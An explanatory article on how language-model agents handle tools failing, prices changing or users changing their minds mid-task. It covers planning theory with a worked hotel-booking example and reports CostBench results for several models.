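# How language-model agents cope when tools, costs or user preferences change in the middle of a task

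## What changes during a task, and what counts as degradation

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task in several steps by calling other software and reading the results. People use agents to book travel, handle customer orders, query databases and write code. These tasks can take minutes or hours, and conditions can change before the agent finishes.

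A good plan can become a bad one when a tool fails, a price changes or the user's preferences change during a task. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Lyon to Berlin on Friday and a hotel within walking distance of the main station, for no more than 400 euros in total. The agent's flight-search tool answers one query, then times out on every later call, so the agent switches to another search tool. Meanwhile, the price of a seat it had listed at 120 euros rises to 190, but the agent receives no notice of the change. Shortly before payment, the traveller writes that they would prefer a train after all. Their requirements for the date, hotel and budget stay the same.

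### How an agent works

A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a search, a booking or a database query. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside software, describes each tool as having a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. A tool call names the tool and fills in those inputs, for example "Lyon", "Berlin" and a date. The result comes back as text or structured data.

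The model's context is the text it receives as input when choosing its next step: its instructions, the list of tools, the user's messages, and its earlier tool calls with their results. A plan is the intended sequence of calls for reaching the goal, whether or not the agent has written it down. The agent works in a loop. In each round, it reads what is new in its context, chooses a next step, and either calls a tool or writes to the user. The result is added to the context for the next round.

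Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, put this loop into symbols that make one difficulty easy to see. Write o for an observation (a tool's result, an error or a message from the user) and a for an action. At step t the agent has the history

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and chooses its next action from that. The true state of the world, which includes the seats left and the prices in force, is not in the history, except in so far as earlier observations recorded it. When the fare goes from 120 to 190 euros, the state changes and the history does not. The old figure stays in the context, looking just as reliable as before, until the agent searches again.

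An agent can also lose information it still needs, because some details persist only if the model repeats them. The Model Context Protocol has no session that links one call to the next, so a server that keeps a shopping basket should return an identifier for the basket, which the model must include in each later call. An agent that drops its plan halfway through a task must still keep such details and the user's original request.

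### The three kinds of change

An environment change is a change in the available tools, their costs or the user's wishes that affects which plan is best. If the fare doubles on an airline the agent would not have chosen anyway, the best plan stays the same and the agent has nothing to adapt to.

Tools change when they stop working, disappear, start to require different inputs or begin to return wrong data. In this research, a "banned" tool is usually one that fails and stays unavailable, not one that a rule forbids. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes "ban tool" events of this kind in a travel-planning experiment. An agent that tries such a tool again wastes a call, which is a much smaller fault than disobeying an instruction.

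Costs change when an option or the use of a tool becomes more or less expensive. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that must buy the cheapest available flight while ticket prices are changing. They produce such changes with triggers, which alter the environment once a condition is met. The condition may depend on the time, the place or what has happened so far. After a price change, the agent's old plan may still run without an error and deliver a valid ticket that is no longer the cheapest.

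*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes in a user's wishes into three types. An addition supplies a new requirement, such as free cancellation. A revision corrects or replaces part of the request, such as when the traveller swaps the flight for a train. A retraction drops a requirement, such as that the hotel be within walking distance of the station. A retraction is often the mildest change because a plan that met all the original requirements normally still meets the remaining ones, though a cheaper plan may now exist.

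Sometimes a change leaves no acceptable plan. If every train on Friday is full, the agent should stop and tell the traveller. Hui and colleagues include tasks of this type, and count one as a success only if the agent recognises that the task has become impossible and informs the user.

### Announced or silent, temporary or permanent

An announced change comes with a message, either an error from a tool or a note from the user. The agent must notice a silent change without any message. In the Berlin trip, the time-outs and the switch to a train are announced, while the fare rise is silent. Other writers call the two kinds explicit and implicit, or loud and quiet. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, counts a time-out, a missing tool and a rejected input name as loud, because the agent receives an error each time. In the quiet fault, the tool returns a result with the right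 type and shape but the wrong content, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 per cent.

Some silent changes are easier to detect than others. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, mention a shop's database that returns a negative stock count, which is obviously wrong. A fare of 190 euros looks odd only when compared with the earlier fare of 120. An agent may have no way to notice a wrong but believable number unless it checks a second source, and if none exists, it is hard to blame the agent for missing the error.

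The disappearance of a tool can be announced to the program around the model but not to the model itself, for which the change is then silent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server whose list of tools changes should notify the programs that have subscribed to such notices, but a program may not act on the notice. *MCP*, a request on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, reports that Cursor's command-line version ignored the notice, so new tools were unavailable until the user restarted the session. The specification also advises programs to pass on errors that arise while a tool runs, such as a departure date in the past, so that the model can correct itself. Passing on errors in the request itself, including a call to an unknown tool, is optional, and the protocol's developer documentation, *Errors*, describes such an error as a response "the model never sees".

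The other distinction is how long a fault lasts. Calling the tool again is sensible if the fault is temporary, but if it is permanent, the agent has to find another way to do the task or, if there is none, stop. Zhu and colleagues combine this distinction with the previous one to get four cases, since announced and silent faults can each be temporary or permanent.

An agent often cannot tell from a single failure whether a fault will affect one call or last for the rest of the task. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, an HTTP 404 ("not found") error can be the first sign of either kind. The name of a fault is not much of a guide either. Kraishan's "missing tool" fault reports a tool as unavailable, but it occurs only once and later calls behave normally. Some retrying is therefore reasonable, since an agent that never retries will abandon working tools, but the agent has to stop retrying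 at some point to finish the task.

### Late disclosure and prior change

Researchers often measure two other things alongside true mid-task changes, and the results do not transfer automatically.

One kind of change is late disclosure, in which a constraint exists from the start but the agent learns of it only partway through the task. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets household tasks of this kind. An agent asked how to get the wrinkles out of a suit may propose an iron, and only then learn that the house has no iron or that the user is uneasy about tools that produce a lot of heat. A travel equivalent is a customer who has always been afraid of flying but mentions it only on seeing the list of flights.

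Late disclosure requires some of the same abilities as a real change, since the agent must revise its plan and keep track of everything it has heard so far. But the agent could have learned about the fear of flying by asking a good question at the outset, while it could not have found out by asking about a fare rise that had not happened yet. An agent that does badly under late disclosure may therefore be poor at asking questions rather than at adapting.

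With users, the boundary between a new requirement and one they hadn't yet stated is not sharp. Zou and colleagues define an addition as starting from a basic or incomplete request that the user later fills out. The agent receives the same message whether the user has just thought of the extra requirement or had it in mind all along.

The other related case is prior change, which happens before the task begins. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) take computing tasks that an agent has already solved and alter the environment so that the old solution no longer works, for example by making a folder read-only when the solution relied on writing to it. The new run starts in the altered environment. Qiao and colleagues change the set of tools between versions of their test, but keep it "fixed throughout execution" of each task.

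In both designs the agent's habits or stored know-how may be out of date, and it must find that out as it works. It does not have to deal with a fact that was true at step two and false at step nine, or with a booking left half-finished under the old conditions. Experiments on prior change are therefore decent evidence about how agents notice and diagnose an unexpected environment, but weaker evidence about replanning, which means working out a new course of action from the point already reached.

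### Measuring the fall

Degradation is the drop in an agent's score when something changes during a task, compared with its score on the same kind of task without the change. Measuring it requires both runs. Suppose an agent completes 35 per cent of a set of tasks in which prices change halfway. If it completes 37 per cent of the same tasks when prices stay fixed, the tasks were already hard for it, and the price change made little difference. If it completes 90 per cent with fixed prices, the change caused most of the failures.

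Researchers then have to choose which score to compare. The task success rate is the share of runs that meet the experiment's test of success, whatever path the agent took. The exact match rate counts only runs in which the agent's tool calls are identical to the reference path, the sequence that the experimenters computed to be best. An agent that finds the right hotel but makes one needless search therefore counts as a success but not as an exact match. The same change can sharply lower one score and barely affect the other.

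The fall in success rate can be measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the rate without the change, and Singh and colleagues use both. If P₀ is the success rate without the change and P₁ is the rate with it, the fall in points is P₀ − P₁ and the relative fall is (P₀ − P₁) / P₀. The two measures can rank agents differently.

| Made-up agent | Score without change | Score with change | Fall in points | Fall in per cent |
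|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 4 | 33 |

Agent A loses the most points and agent B the largest share of its successes. Agent C loses very few points, but only because it started with a score of 12 and could not lose more than that. Points are the natural unit for estimating how many extra failures to expect per hundred tasks. Percentages are better for comparing agents that started from different levels, although they become unstable when the starting score is small. Singh and colleagues advise reading the gap together with the two scores behind it, since its size depends partly on the agent's initial competence.

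The results also depend heavily on what the run without the change contains. Zou and colleagues compare agents that receive the user's new message with agents that never receive it, and score both against what the user finally wanted. An agent that is never told about the train will book a flight and fail. This baseline is a floor, and the improvement over it shows how much the agent gained from the message. Measuring how much the change of mind lowered the agent's score would require a comparison with an agent that had the final request from the start.

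Two runs of the same agent on the same task can also end differently by chance, even when nothing goes wrong, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. To account for this, Kraishan scores each faulty run against a fault-free run of the same model, then scores fault-free runs against each other to measure how much they differ. Kraishan counts only a drop beyond that level as an effect of the fault.

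Even in a well-matched comparison, a score can fall after a change because the agent adapted poorly or because the new task is harder. For example, a train journey with two connections takes more searches and bookings than a direct flight, so an agent that adapts well still has more chances to make a mistake. Singh and colleagues partly separate these causes with a third version of each task, in which the environment has changed and the instructions state the change without saying how to handle it. If an agent scored 80 with no change, 50 with an undisclosed change and 65 with a disclosed one, disclosure would have recovered half of the 30-point fall, which would suggest that this half came from having to discover the change. The remaining 15 points could reflect poor replanning or a harder task, and these three scores are not enough to separate the two.

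The evidence on how agents cope comes partly from planning theory, which is used to work out what a good response would be, and partly from experiments that change tools, costs or preferences under controlled conditions. Some of these experiments use fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail or return wrong data. Others use a simulated user, which is a language model or script that plays the person giving instructions. In further experiments, researchers supply an ability the agent seems to lack and check whether its score recovers. Records of real use add evidence from outside experiments.

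## What planning theory says a good response would be

Planning algorithms can compute exactly the best response to a change, provided that someone first writes the task in a suitable form. For tasks with tools and costs, a convenient form is a graph, a set of points with arrows between them.

### A task as a graph

Qian and colleagues represent their travel tasks as a graph. Each point is a state, meaning the set of information the agent has obtained so far. Each arrow, or edge, is a tool call that leads from one state to another at a certain cost. The agent can make a call only if it already has the inputs the tool requires. Calls add information but never remove it, because earlier results stay in the agent's context. The best plan is the path with the lowest total cost from the starting state to a state that contains the final result.

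Suppose finding a hotel in Berlin takes four steps. Step A turns the traveller's wishes into a search profile, B searches for hotels that fit the profile, C removes those without a free room, and D picks one. Each step needs the output of the step before it. Each step has its own tool, and combined tools do two or three consecutive steps in one call and return only the last output. This layout follows an example in the instructions that Qian and colleagues give their agents, but the costs here are made up. A costs 20 units, B 18, C 22 and D 19. The combined tools cost 37 for AB, 41.5 for BC, 40 for CD, 61 for ABC and 58 for BCD.

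| Path | Sum | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 + 18 + 22 + 19 | 79 |
| AB, C, D | 37 + 22 + 19 | 78 |
| A, BC, D | 20 + 41.5 + 19 | 80.5 |
| A, B, CD | 20 + 18 + 40 | 78 |
| AB, CD | 37 + 40 | 77 |
| ABC, D | 61 + 19 | 80 |
| A, BCD | 20 + 58 | 78 |

The cheapest path is AB then CD, at 77. The most expensive path costs only 3.5 more, so an agent that chooses badly here loses little money, but any path except AB then CD would fail an exact-match test.

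### Finding the cheapest path

Dijkstra's algorithm (1959) finds the lowest-cost path without listing every path. It records the lowest cost found so far for reaching each state. In each round it selects the unprocessed state with the lowest recorded cost, follows every edge out of it, and lowers a recorded cost wherever the new route costs less. Since no edge has a negative cost, a state's recorded cost is final once the algorithm selects it, because any other route would have to pass through a state that already costs at least as much to reach.

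In the hotel task the algorithm needs four rounds before it takes up the goal. The table gives the recorded costs after each one.

| State taken up | A done | B done | C done | D done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, at 0 | 20 | 37 | 61 | none yet |
| A done, at 20 | 20 | 37 | 61 | 78 |
| B done, at 37 | 20 | 37 | 59 | 77 |
| C done, at 59 | 20 | 37 | 59 | 77 |

A simpler rule is to call whichever tool costs least per step. Qian and colleagues use a rule of this kind as a baseline for their agents. It happens to produce the best plan in the hotel task, but it ignores how each choice affects the cost of later steps. If C cost 19.5 and D cost 22, an agent following the rule would choose C after AB, because 19.5 is less than CD's 20 per step. The last two steps would then cost 41.5 instead of 40.

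To replan when something changes, the planner updates the graph and runs the same search again from the agent's current state. It leaves out the cost of calls already made when comparing plans, because no later choice can recover that cost.

### Three changes to the same task

Suppose the agent has called AB, paid 37 and is about to call CD. Here are three things that could happen next, each on its own.

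**The combined tool fails.** CD stops working permanently, and the failed call adds no cost. The best remaining route is C then D, which costs 41 and brings the total to 78. Restarting from the beginning would cost at least 78 on top of the 37 already spent, for a total of at least 115.

**Prices change.** C now costs 17, D costs 16 and CD costs 38. The cheapest route from here is C then D, for 33, so an agent that keeps to its old plan of using CD wastes 5 units. The mistake is hard to spot because the agent pays 75 in total, which is less than the 77 it expected.

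**The traveller now prefers a quiet guesthouse to a large hotel.** This invalidates the search profile from step A and the hotel list built from it, so the agent has to start again and spend another 77, for a total of 114. An agent that ignored the message would spend only 77 in total but end up with the wrong hotel, so costs are worth comparing only between runs that reach the current goal. If the traveller instead changed the date, and the date mattered only for the availability check in step C, the agent could continue from where it was and spend another 40.

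Qian and colleagues construct their reference paths the same way, joining the best plan up to each change to the best plan after it. This is the best an agent can do without foresight, but a worse planner can still beat it by luck. Suppose one agent starts with AB while another chooses A followed by BCD, which costs 1 unit more. If CD then fails and the price of C rises to 30, the first agent ends up paying 86 and the second still pays 78. Because a lower total does not necessarily mean a better path, Qian and colleagues do not compare total costs in runs with changes.

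### How many paths there are, and how many failures a task survives

Seven paths are easy to list by hand, but the number grows quickly with the length of the task. Each path is a way of cutting a row of n steps into consecutive pieces. There are n − 1 gaps between the steps, and each gap either has a cut or does not, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ possibilities. One of these has no cuts at all and would need a tool for the full run, which does not exist. The number of paths is therefore

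2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

or 7 for four steps, 15 for five and 127 for eight.

The number of tools grows much more slowly. There is one for every run of consecutive steps except the full one, or n(n + 1)/2 − 1 in total, which is 9 tools for four steps and 35 for eight. Dijkstra's algorithm considers each tool at most once, so it needs at most 35 additions for an eight-step task. Qian and colleagues instruct the agent to list every path and add up its cost, which takes 127 sums for eight steps. An agent that lists only some of the paths writes much less but may miss the best one.

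Having many paths also makes a task robust. Qian and colleagues prove that a task of this type can still be finished after any n − 2 of its tools have failed. There are n − 1 paths that consist of two calls, one for each place where the row can be cut. In the hotel task they are A then BCD, AB then CD, and ABC then D. No tool appears in more than one of these paths, so each failure breaks at most one of them, and at least one is still intact after n − 2 failures.

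The guarantee does not extend to n − 1 failures, because if all n − 1 tools that include the first step fail (A, AB and ABC in the hotel task), the agent cannot begin. Two failures should therefore never make an agent give up on a four-step task of this type, but three might, depending on which tools fail.

The proof guarantees a path only from the start of the task, so an agent in the middle of it may have to go back to use one. If C and CD both fail after the agent has called AB, it cannot move forward from its list of hotels. It can still call A and then BCD, but this repeats work it has already done and costs another 78 units, bringing the total to 115. If the traveller had set a limit of 100 units, the right response would be to stop and ask.

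### The abilities a good response requires

The hotel task also shows which abilities an agent needs. They are easier to tell apart if we look at what happens when each is missing.

| Ability | In the hotel task | If the ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | See that C, D and CD have new prices | The agent pays 38 for the last two steps instead of 33 |
| Diagnose it | Judge whether CD has failed for one call or for good | The agent keeps calling a dead tool, or abandons a working one |
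| Update the goal and the state | Treat the old search profile as void when the traveller's wishes change | The agent books a large hotel for someone who wants a guesthouse |
| Search for a new plan | Compare CD with C then D | The agent finishes by a dearer route |
| Keep what is still valid | Continue from AB when only CD has failed | The agent starts again and pays 115 instead of 78 |
| Stop if nothing works | Tell the traveller when A, AB and ABC have all failed | The agent goes on calling tools, or makes up an answer |

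Work on robots and other automated planners divides the job in a similar way, but usually adds a stage between diagnosis and search in which the system decides whether the change matters. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues) describes a method by Fritz and McIlraith for this stage. Before execution, the planner records for each step the conditions under which the plan remains the best one. When something unexpected happens, it checks those conditions and makes a new plan only if one of them no longer holds. In the hotel task after AB, the condition is that CD costs no more than C and D together, so even a doubling of B's price would make no difference. The condition still holds if CD's price rises from 40 to 40.9, but not if it rises to 42.

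### When checking and retrying pay off

An agent can look for silent changes as often as it likes, but looking may cost money or time. Let p be the chance that a change has made another plan better, s the saving if the agent finds out in time, and c the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

p × s > c

With the price change above, s is 5. If a check costs 1 unit, it is worth making only when the chance of such a change is above 20 per cent. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the current prices are in the tool descriptions, so the agent only has to reread them to check for a change, and it should do so at every step.

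The chance that something has changed also grows with the time since the last check. If each step carries a 5 per cent chance of a relevant change, the chance of at least one change is 19 per cent after four steps and 23 per cent after five. With the same saving and cost of checking, the agent should check about every five steps. This is a simplification, because the possible saving varies. It shrinks as the remaining work shrinks, and it is largest just before a step that the agent cannot undo, such as a payment. At that point, if a fare may have risen by 70 euros, a search costing a few cents is almost always worth it.

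Similar arithmetic applies to diagnosis. Suppose CD has failed once, another failed call would cost 2 units, and q is the chance that the fault was temporary. A successful retry saves 1 unit, since CD costs 40 and the alternative costs 41. Retrying is worthwhile if q × 1 is greater than (1 − q) × 2, so the agent should retry only if it thinks the chance of a temporary fault is above 67 per cent. If C had also failed for good, the alternative would be the long way round, which costs 78, and a successful retry would save 38. The agent should then retry even if the chance is just over 5 per cent. How persistent an agent should be with a broken tool therefore depends heavily on its alternatives, and a fixed rule such as "retry three times" will be wrong in many cases.

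### Replanning from scratch or repairing the old plan

In all of these calculations the agent makes a new plan from its current state. Planning researchers have argued for decades over whether to repair the old plan instead. Repair came first. According to Talamadupula and colleagues, the 1972 robot planner STRIPS responded to a failure by looking for actions that would return the robot to a point where it could resume its original plan. The two arguments for repair are that it might take less computation and that it might cause less disruption.

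Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, tested the argument about computation by comparing the worst-case difficulty of making a plan with that of adapting an existing plan to a new situation. They proved that when planning is hard, adapting a plan is hard too, even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition and the planner may discard any amount of the old plan.

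Requiring a planner to keep steps from its old plan can make replanning harder. Nebel and Koehler showed that for some tasks, a planner can quickly decide whether any plan exists, but deciding whether there is a plan that keeps a given number of the old steps is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The second problem is harder because the planner has to find a solution that overlaps enough with the old plan and can't accept just any solution.

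These results concern the worst case, and Nebel and Koehler say that reuse may still save time in some situations. Later experiments found that it did. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared replanning from scratch with their own repair method, and found that repair changed less of the old plan and could produce the new one more efficiently. This is compatible with the worst-case results because the repair method aimed to keep much of the old plan but didn't guarantee keeping as much as possible, which is the requirement Nebel and Koehler had found so computationally demanding.

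Fox and colleagues argued mainly that stability, the similarity between the old plan and the new one, is valuable in itself. People who have approved or are following a plan find a slightly altered version easier to check than a completely new one. They measured the difference between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. Replacing CD with C then D in the hotel task gives a difference of 3, because one call disappears and two appear. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that this measure ignores order. A plan that checks for a free room and then pays has a difference of zero from one that pays and then checks.

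Talamadupula and colleagues propose looking at commitments instead. If one Mars rover relies on another to send its data back to Earth, the second rover can change the rest of its plan so long as it still sends the data. For the traveller to Berlin, meeting a friend who is waiting at the station at six o'clock is a commitment, while the order in which the agent searched the hotel websites is not. Talamadupula and colleagues also count up-front payments that make a plan possible as commitments. This agrees with Nebel and Koehler's view that keeping as many old steps as possible makes sense only if dropping them has a downside.

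The graph can represent commitments by including a cost for breaking them. Suppose the agent had reserved CD, with a cancellation fee, before the prices changed. Switching to C then D saves 5 units before the fee, so the agent should switch if the fee is 3 and keep the reservation if it is 6. Once the graph includes these fees, a search from the current state will keep the old steps that are worth keeping, so the agent needs no separate rule in favour of repair.

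A planner can also reuse its earlier search without keeping its earlier plan. *D\* Lite* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) describes an algorithm that does this for robots crossing unknown ground. The robot treats any square it has not seen as passable, follows the shortest route and recalculates when it meets an obstacle. The algorithm stores the distance to the goal from each square it has examined. After a change, it recalculates only the distances that have changed and that matter for the route from the robot's current position. The result is still a shortest route, as if the robot had searched from scratch.

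In the hotel task, the agent would have stored 40 as the lowest cost of finishing after AB and 19 as the lowest cost of finishing after step C. When CD fails, the 19 is still correct, and the agent only has to change the 40 to 22 + 19 = 41. The figures for earlier states may now be wrong too, but the agent can ignore them because it has already passed those states.

Koenig and Likhachev tested the method in simulation on randomly generated grids with 10 to 40 per cent of the squares blocked. They compared it with one version that searched from scratch each time and another that had no distance estimate to guide it. The full method did better than both, reducing the number of squares it processed by more than a factor of seven. Many roboticists adopted the idea, and IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning* lists a Mars rover and the winner of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, among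 the vehicles that have used it.

The algorithm handles edges whose weights rise or fall or that become impassable, and it indicates when no known route is left. The calculation is the same whether the world has changed or the robot has only corrected incorrect information about it. Late disclosure therefore leads to the same search as a real mid-task change, once the new fact is known.

For tasks with a few dozen tools, a computer can search from scratch almost instantly, so the argument about computation is weak there. It is stronger for a language model that works through the sums in writing, because each sum takes time and could introduce a mistake. Such a model could benefit from keeping its earlier list of paths and correcting only the figures that have changed.

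### What the graph leaves out

An ordinary algorithm solves the hotel task easily because it is given the graph. A language-model agent has to infer the graph from tool descriptions, error messages and the traveller's remarks. It must work out that "somewhere quieter would be nice" makes the search profile invalid, and whether "service unavailable" means that an edge has been removed. Qian and colleagues defend testing models on similar grounds, arguing that an algorithm running on the graph skips the problem of understanding what the user wants, which is often vague.

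The calculations also assume that the agent knows the costs and can trust the results it gets from its tools. If a tool returns a believable but wrong list of hotels, the agent will appear to be making progress, but even a perfect search from that point will produce a wrong result. The agent also rarely knows the probabilities p and q in the rules for checking and retrying, so it has to estimate them from the error message and its earlier calls.

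We also can't tell from the cost of a run which ability the agent lacked. An agent that pays 38 instead of 33 after the price change may have overlooked the new prices, or read them correctly and added them up wrongly. A record of what the agent wrote during the run can help distinguish the two.

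## A travel-planning experiment that changes tools, costs and preferences

In CostBench, Liu, Qian and colleagues test travel-planning agents by changing tools, costs and preferences under one set of rules. The test uses the kind of graph described above, so a program can compute the best response to each change and compare it with the agent's calls. The researchers released the test in November 2025 and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

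### The tasks and the prices

The test has 381 requests of six kinds: choosing a destination, transport, accommodation, an attraction, a place to eat or a place to shop. Each request expresses four preferences. For transport, these are the type of vehicle, the class, a priority such as speed or scenery, and an extra such as a meal service. GPT-4o rewrote the preferences in everyday language, so a wish for luxury might become a remark that money is no concern. The agent has to translate that remark back into a fixed label such as "luxury_class", because the first tool accepts nothing else.

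The agent then searches for options, filters them and selects one. A five-step task has two filtering steps, and an eight-step task has five. Each tool returns an identifier that the next tool requires, so the agent cannot skip a step by guessing. After the first step, the traveller's wishes no longer matter, and the agent only has to find the cheapest way to complete the remaining steps.

Single-step tools cost between 15 and 25 units, and the program draws new prices for every request. A combined tool costs the sum of its steps plus a small random amount, which can be negative. For a tool that covers k steps, this amount has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √k units, or about 0.14 for two steps and 0.2 for four. All the paths through a five-step task therefore cost nearly the same, typically around 100 units, and the random amounts determine which path is cheapest. The best and worst paths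 were 3.5 units apart in the hotel task, but the difference in CostBench is usually less than 1 unit.

Every path has the same expected cost so that an agent has to compare the actual prices and cannot do well simply by making as few calls as possible.

The agent's instructions are to list every path, add up the costs and choose the lowest total. If two paths tie, it should choose the one with fewer calls. At each step it should also check "if anything about the tool changes", including its cost and availability. An agent that misses a change has therefore ignored an explicit instruction. Even an agent that does well might not look for changes without being told to.

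### The four events

| Event | What the program does | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Banned tool | Makes the tool that the agent is calling fail, and keeps it unavailable | An error message |
| Preference change | Replaces the traveller's preferences with those from another request | A message from the user |
| Cost change | Draws new prices for all tools | The prices in the tool descriptions |
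| Removed tools | Withdraws all combined tools of a certain length | The list of available tools |

The agent is told about bans and preference changes, but not about cost changes or removals. A ban always interferes with the agent's plan because the program waits for the agent to call a tool and then disables it. A removal may not affect the plan, since the agent might not have intended to use any of the removed tools. Every task can still be solved after a ban, because of the proof described above, and after a removal, because the single-step tools always remain.

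To decide how many calls to wait before the next change, the program divides the number of calls in the best remaining plan by the number of changes still to come and rounds down. If the best plan has six calls and the program will make three changes, the first comes after two calls. The program repeats the calculation after each change, because the best remaining plan may have become longer or shorter. The researchers wanted to avoid bunching the changes at the start or end of a run.

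The researchers also wanted every agent that follows the reference path to meet the same changes at the same points. An agent that has strayed from the path may meet its second change at a different point. They argue that this is fair because such an agent has already failed the exact-match test. This argument holds for the exact match rate but not for their other path measure, edit distance, which depends on how far the agent strays.

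The edit distance between two paths is the number of calls that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The researchers also divide it by the number of calls in the longer path, which gives a figure from 0 for identical paths to 1 for completely different ones. They use this normalised distance to compare agents' paths with the reference path and to measure how much each event changes the reference path.

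### Results obtained under an old preference

When the traveller in the hotel task asked for a guesthouse, the agent had to start again because its search profile described a large hotel. CostBench's rules are less clear about whether the agent must start again. According to the researchers, results stay available for the whole run, a preference change does not change the graph, and the reference path continues from the agent's current state. Taken literally, these rules would let the agent keep using the old search profile. The best remaining calls would be the same as before, so an agent that ignored the user's message could score an exact match.

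The published figures suggest that the program doesn't follow the written rules exactly. After a preference change, the normalised distance between the old and new reference paths is 0.295 on average, whereas under the literal rules it would be 0. If the agent instead had to start again after its first call, the new reference path would have one extra call, and the distance would be 1/3 for an original plan of two calls and 1/4 for a plan of three. The reported average lies between those values, so the program probably makes the agent redo work for the new preferences, even though the written rules leave this out.

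CostBench takes the new preferences from a different request of the same kind, so several can change at once. Someone who wanted a fast, luxurious flight may now want a cheap, scenic bus ride. Real travellers more often change one detail and expect the agent to remember the rest, so CostBench provides little evidence about whether agents keep earlier requirements after a partial change.

### Scores when nothing changes

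Liu, Qian and colleagues first tested ten models with fixed tools, prices and preferences. The table shows the models' results on five-step tasks, along with those of a greedy rule that always calls the tool with the lowest cost per step. The percentage of correct answers covers only runs where the agent reached a final result.

| Model | Exact match rate, % | Correct final answer, % |
|---|---|---|
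| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8 | 93.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.3 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 90.3 |
| Greedy rule | 10.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 63.3 |

Most of the models could complete the task but had trouble finding the cheapest way to do it. GPT-4o gave the correct answer about as often as GPT-5, yet it matched the reference path in only 13.7 per cent of runs, barely more often than the greedy rule did.

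An exact match with the reference path does not guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-5 matched the path more often than it returned the right option. This could happen when it mislabelled the traveller's preferences in the first call but still called the right tools in the right order.

The gap between finishing a task and finishing it cheaply widened as tasks got longer. At eight steps, the number of possible paths had grown from 15 to 127. GPT-5's exact match rate was 74.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 35.2 per cent, although both gave correct answers in more than 91 per cent of completed runs. The three Qwen models all scored below 7 per cent on exact match.

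The researchers looked for an explanation in the plans the agents wrote before acting. They used GPT-4o-mini to count the paths each plan listed, and divided the count by the number of paths that exist. GPT-5 listed the largest share, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and then the Qwen models. Their exact match rates followed the same order. The share fell as the tasks became longer.

Failing to list the cheapest path plausibly makes an agent miss it, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of models, and a stronger model may both list more paths and add up their costs more accurately. The counting method also ignored whether the listed paths were valid. Many agents left out paths even though the instructions included a worked example that listed all seven paths for a four-step task.

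Some agents also lost track of what they had already done. The most common error was calling a tool before obtaining the inputs it needed. Llama-3.1-8B did so 347 times across the test, GPT-4o 318 times and DeepSeek-V3.1 314 times. In one run, Qwen3-14B had to find a place to shop. It reached that goal on its third call and then made three more calls. In another run, it worked out the user's preferences for an attraction and then called a combined tool that worked them out again.

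These mistakes matter for replanning because an agent that misjudges what it already has will plan from the wrong starting point. But they can't explain most of the drop in the two strongest models' scores after a change, since Gemini made no calls with missing inputs and GPT-5 made only one.

### Scores after one change

Cost changes reduced performance the most. In five-step tasks, GPT-5's exact match rate fell by around 20 percentage points, a loss of roughly a fifth of its exact matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell by almost 40 points, a loss of nearly half.

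| Event | Fall in exact match rate | Average movement of the reference path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost change | About 20 points for GPT-5, almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.378 |
| Banned tool | About 5 to 10 points for both | 0.538 |
| Preference change | A consistent fall for all models tested | 0.295 |
| Removed tools | No consistent effect | 0.214 |

Liu, Qian and colleagues also report that GPT-5 scored 34.91 per cent in the hardest cost-change setting. This setting probably used eight-step tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 74.8 per cent with fixed prices. If so, the cost change lowered its score by 40 points, twice as much as in short tasks.

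Falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance. In the five-step tasks without changes, the 95 per cent margin of error was about 1 point for GPT-5 and 3 points for Gemini. It is less certain that a ban lowered Gemini's score, because a fall of 5 points would not be far outside the margin of error for the difference between the two scores.

Removing tools takes away some good options, but it sometimes had little effect. The researchers think this is because it also leaves fewer paths to compare. In a five-step task, for example, removing all two-step tools reduces the number of paths from 15 to 6. An agent that lists six paths in either case would cover less than half of them before the removal and all of them afterwards.

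### Scores after several changes

In seven-step tasks, Gemini's exact match rate fell from around 45 per cent with no changes to about 10 per cent after three cost changes. Qwen3-14B's rate fell to zero after two. Repeated bans also lowered both models' scores substantially.

The researchers conclude that agents struggle to stay aware of costs under repeated disruption. But the figures don't necessarily mean that agents handle a third change worse than the first. An exact match requires the agent to respond correctly every time, so the chances multiply. Suppose an agent starts at 45 per cent and has a 60 per cent chance of handling each change correctly. After three changes its expected score is

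45 × 0.6³ ≈ 10 per cent

which is close to Gemini's result. The agent in this calculation is equally good at handling every change. To find out whether real agents become confused as changes accumulate, one would have to look at how often they respond correctly to the third change after handling the first two correctly.

### Is noticing the main difficulty?

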